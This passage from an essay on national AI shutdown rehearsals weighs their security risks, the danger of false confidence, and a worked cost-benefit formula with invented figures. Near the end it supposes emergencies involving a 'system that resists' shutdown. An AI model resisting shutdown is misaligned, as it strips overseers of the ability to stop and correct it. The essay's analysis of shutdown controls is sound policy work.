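Opponents also worry about the switch itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to requiring one at all. A channel that can remove a model from a country within minutes would be valuable to a hacker or a hostile government, and each rehearsal would show more people how it works. But developers can already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did in June, so a rehearsal would not create that power. A new channel for outside orders would give attackers another way in, and the developer would need to secure it before using it in a rehearsal.

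A successful rehearsal could also make people overconfident. A minister might hear that "the AI shutdown worked" and conclude that the country could stop a rogue system. The organisers can reduce this risk by reporting exactly what they tested and found. For example, they might report that staff withdrew a cooperative model from one country in 14 minutes, and that three customers found a dependency they hadn't known about.

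A developer that has never deliberately withdrawn a model should therefore start with the smaller tests. Once those stop revealing faults, the full hour-long shutdown becomes more worth doing, because the remaining problems are likely to be ones that appear only when everyone loses the model at the same time.

### When would the rehearsal pay for itself?

A rough calculation shows how much harm would be acceptable. Let d be the yearly chance of an emergency that requires a shutdown, g the amount by which the rehearsal raises the chance that the shutdown succeeds, L the loss that a successful shutdown would avert, and T the number of years before the improvement wears off. The rehearsal does more good than harm if

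expected harm < d × g × L × T.

Suppose d is 1%, g is 10 percentage points and T is one year. Then the limit is 0.01 × 0.10 × L, or a thousandth of L. If a successful shutdown would avert a loss of £10 billion, the rehearsal is worthwhile as long as its expected harm is below £10 million. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable harm, as a share of L | If L is £10 billion |
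|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 | £10 million |
| Yearly chance of an emergency is 5% | 1 in 200 | £50 million |
| Yearly chance of an emergency is 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | £1 million |
| Success rises by 30 points | 3 in 1,000 | £30 million |
| Success rises by 1 point | 1 in 10,000 | £1 million |
| Improvement lasts three years | 3 in 1,000 | £30 million |
| Improvement lasts three months | 1 in 4,000 | £2.5 million |
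| 0.1% chance, 1 point and three months together | 1 in 400,000 | £25,000 |

The limit changes in proportion to each number, so three cautious guesses together reduce it by a factor of 400. It also changes in proportion to L, so if a shutdown would avert only £1 billion in losses, every figure in the last column falls by nine-tenths.

The expected harm has two parts, ordinary disruption and the risk of an accident. If two million people each lose 50p worth of time, the disruption costs £1 million. A one in 1,000 chance of a £2 billion accident would add £2 million on average. The total would be £3 million, well within the starting limit. But if the chance of the accident is one in 200, the total is £11 million and the rehearsal isn't worth it.

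The outage records can't settle which of these is right. The two trackers counted 39 incidents in about a year. Even if none of them caused a serious accident, the risk could be as high as about 8% per incident, by the rule for harmless tests used earlier. But if an hour's outage had a one in 200 chance of causing a £2 billion accident, 39 incidents a year would already cause one about every five years. One rehearsal would add very little to that danger, and it might show people how to reduce it. This argument covers only the loss of the model, not the harms from the rehearsal itself, such as a mistaken order or a filter that nobody switched back on.

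In the starting case, if the worst accident in a rehearsal could be as bad as the emergency, the probability of that accident would have to be below one in 1,000, even if the hour did no other harm. The developer would need about 3,000 harmless rehearsals to show this from experience, so it would instead have to keep the rehearsal small enough to make such an accident practically impossible.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of a rehearsal, because it multiplies averages. Suppose nine emergencies in ten involve a cooperative model, perhaps one that criminals are misusing, and a shutdown would avert a loss of £1 billion. The tenth involves a system that resists, and a shutdown would avert a loss of £91 billion. The average loss is £10 billion. If the rehearsal raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in the first kind of emergency and not at all in the second, the average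 rise is 9 points, and the formula gives a limit of £9 million. The true benefit is only 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.10 × £1 billion, or £900,000, because most of the possible loss is in the emergencies that the rehearsal doesn't help with.

The developer also has to compare the full hour with cheaper tests rather than with doing nothing. If practice orders, trials on 1% of requests and customers' own tests would provide 8 of the 10 points, the full hour adds only 2. The rehearsal would then be worthwhile only if its expected harm were below £2 million, so one with an expected harm of £3 million would no longer be justified.
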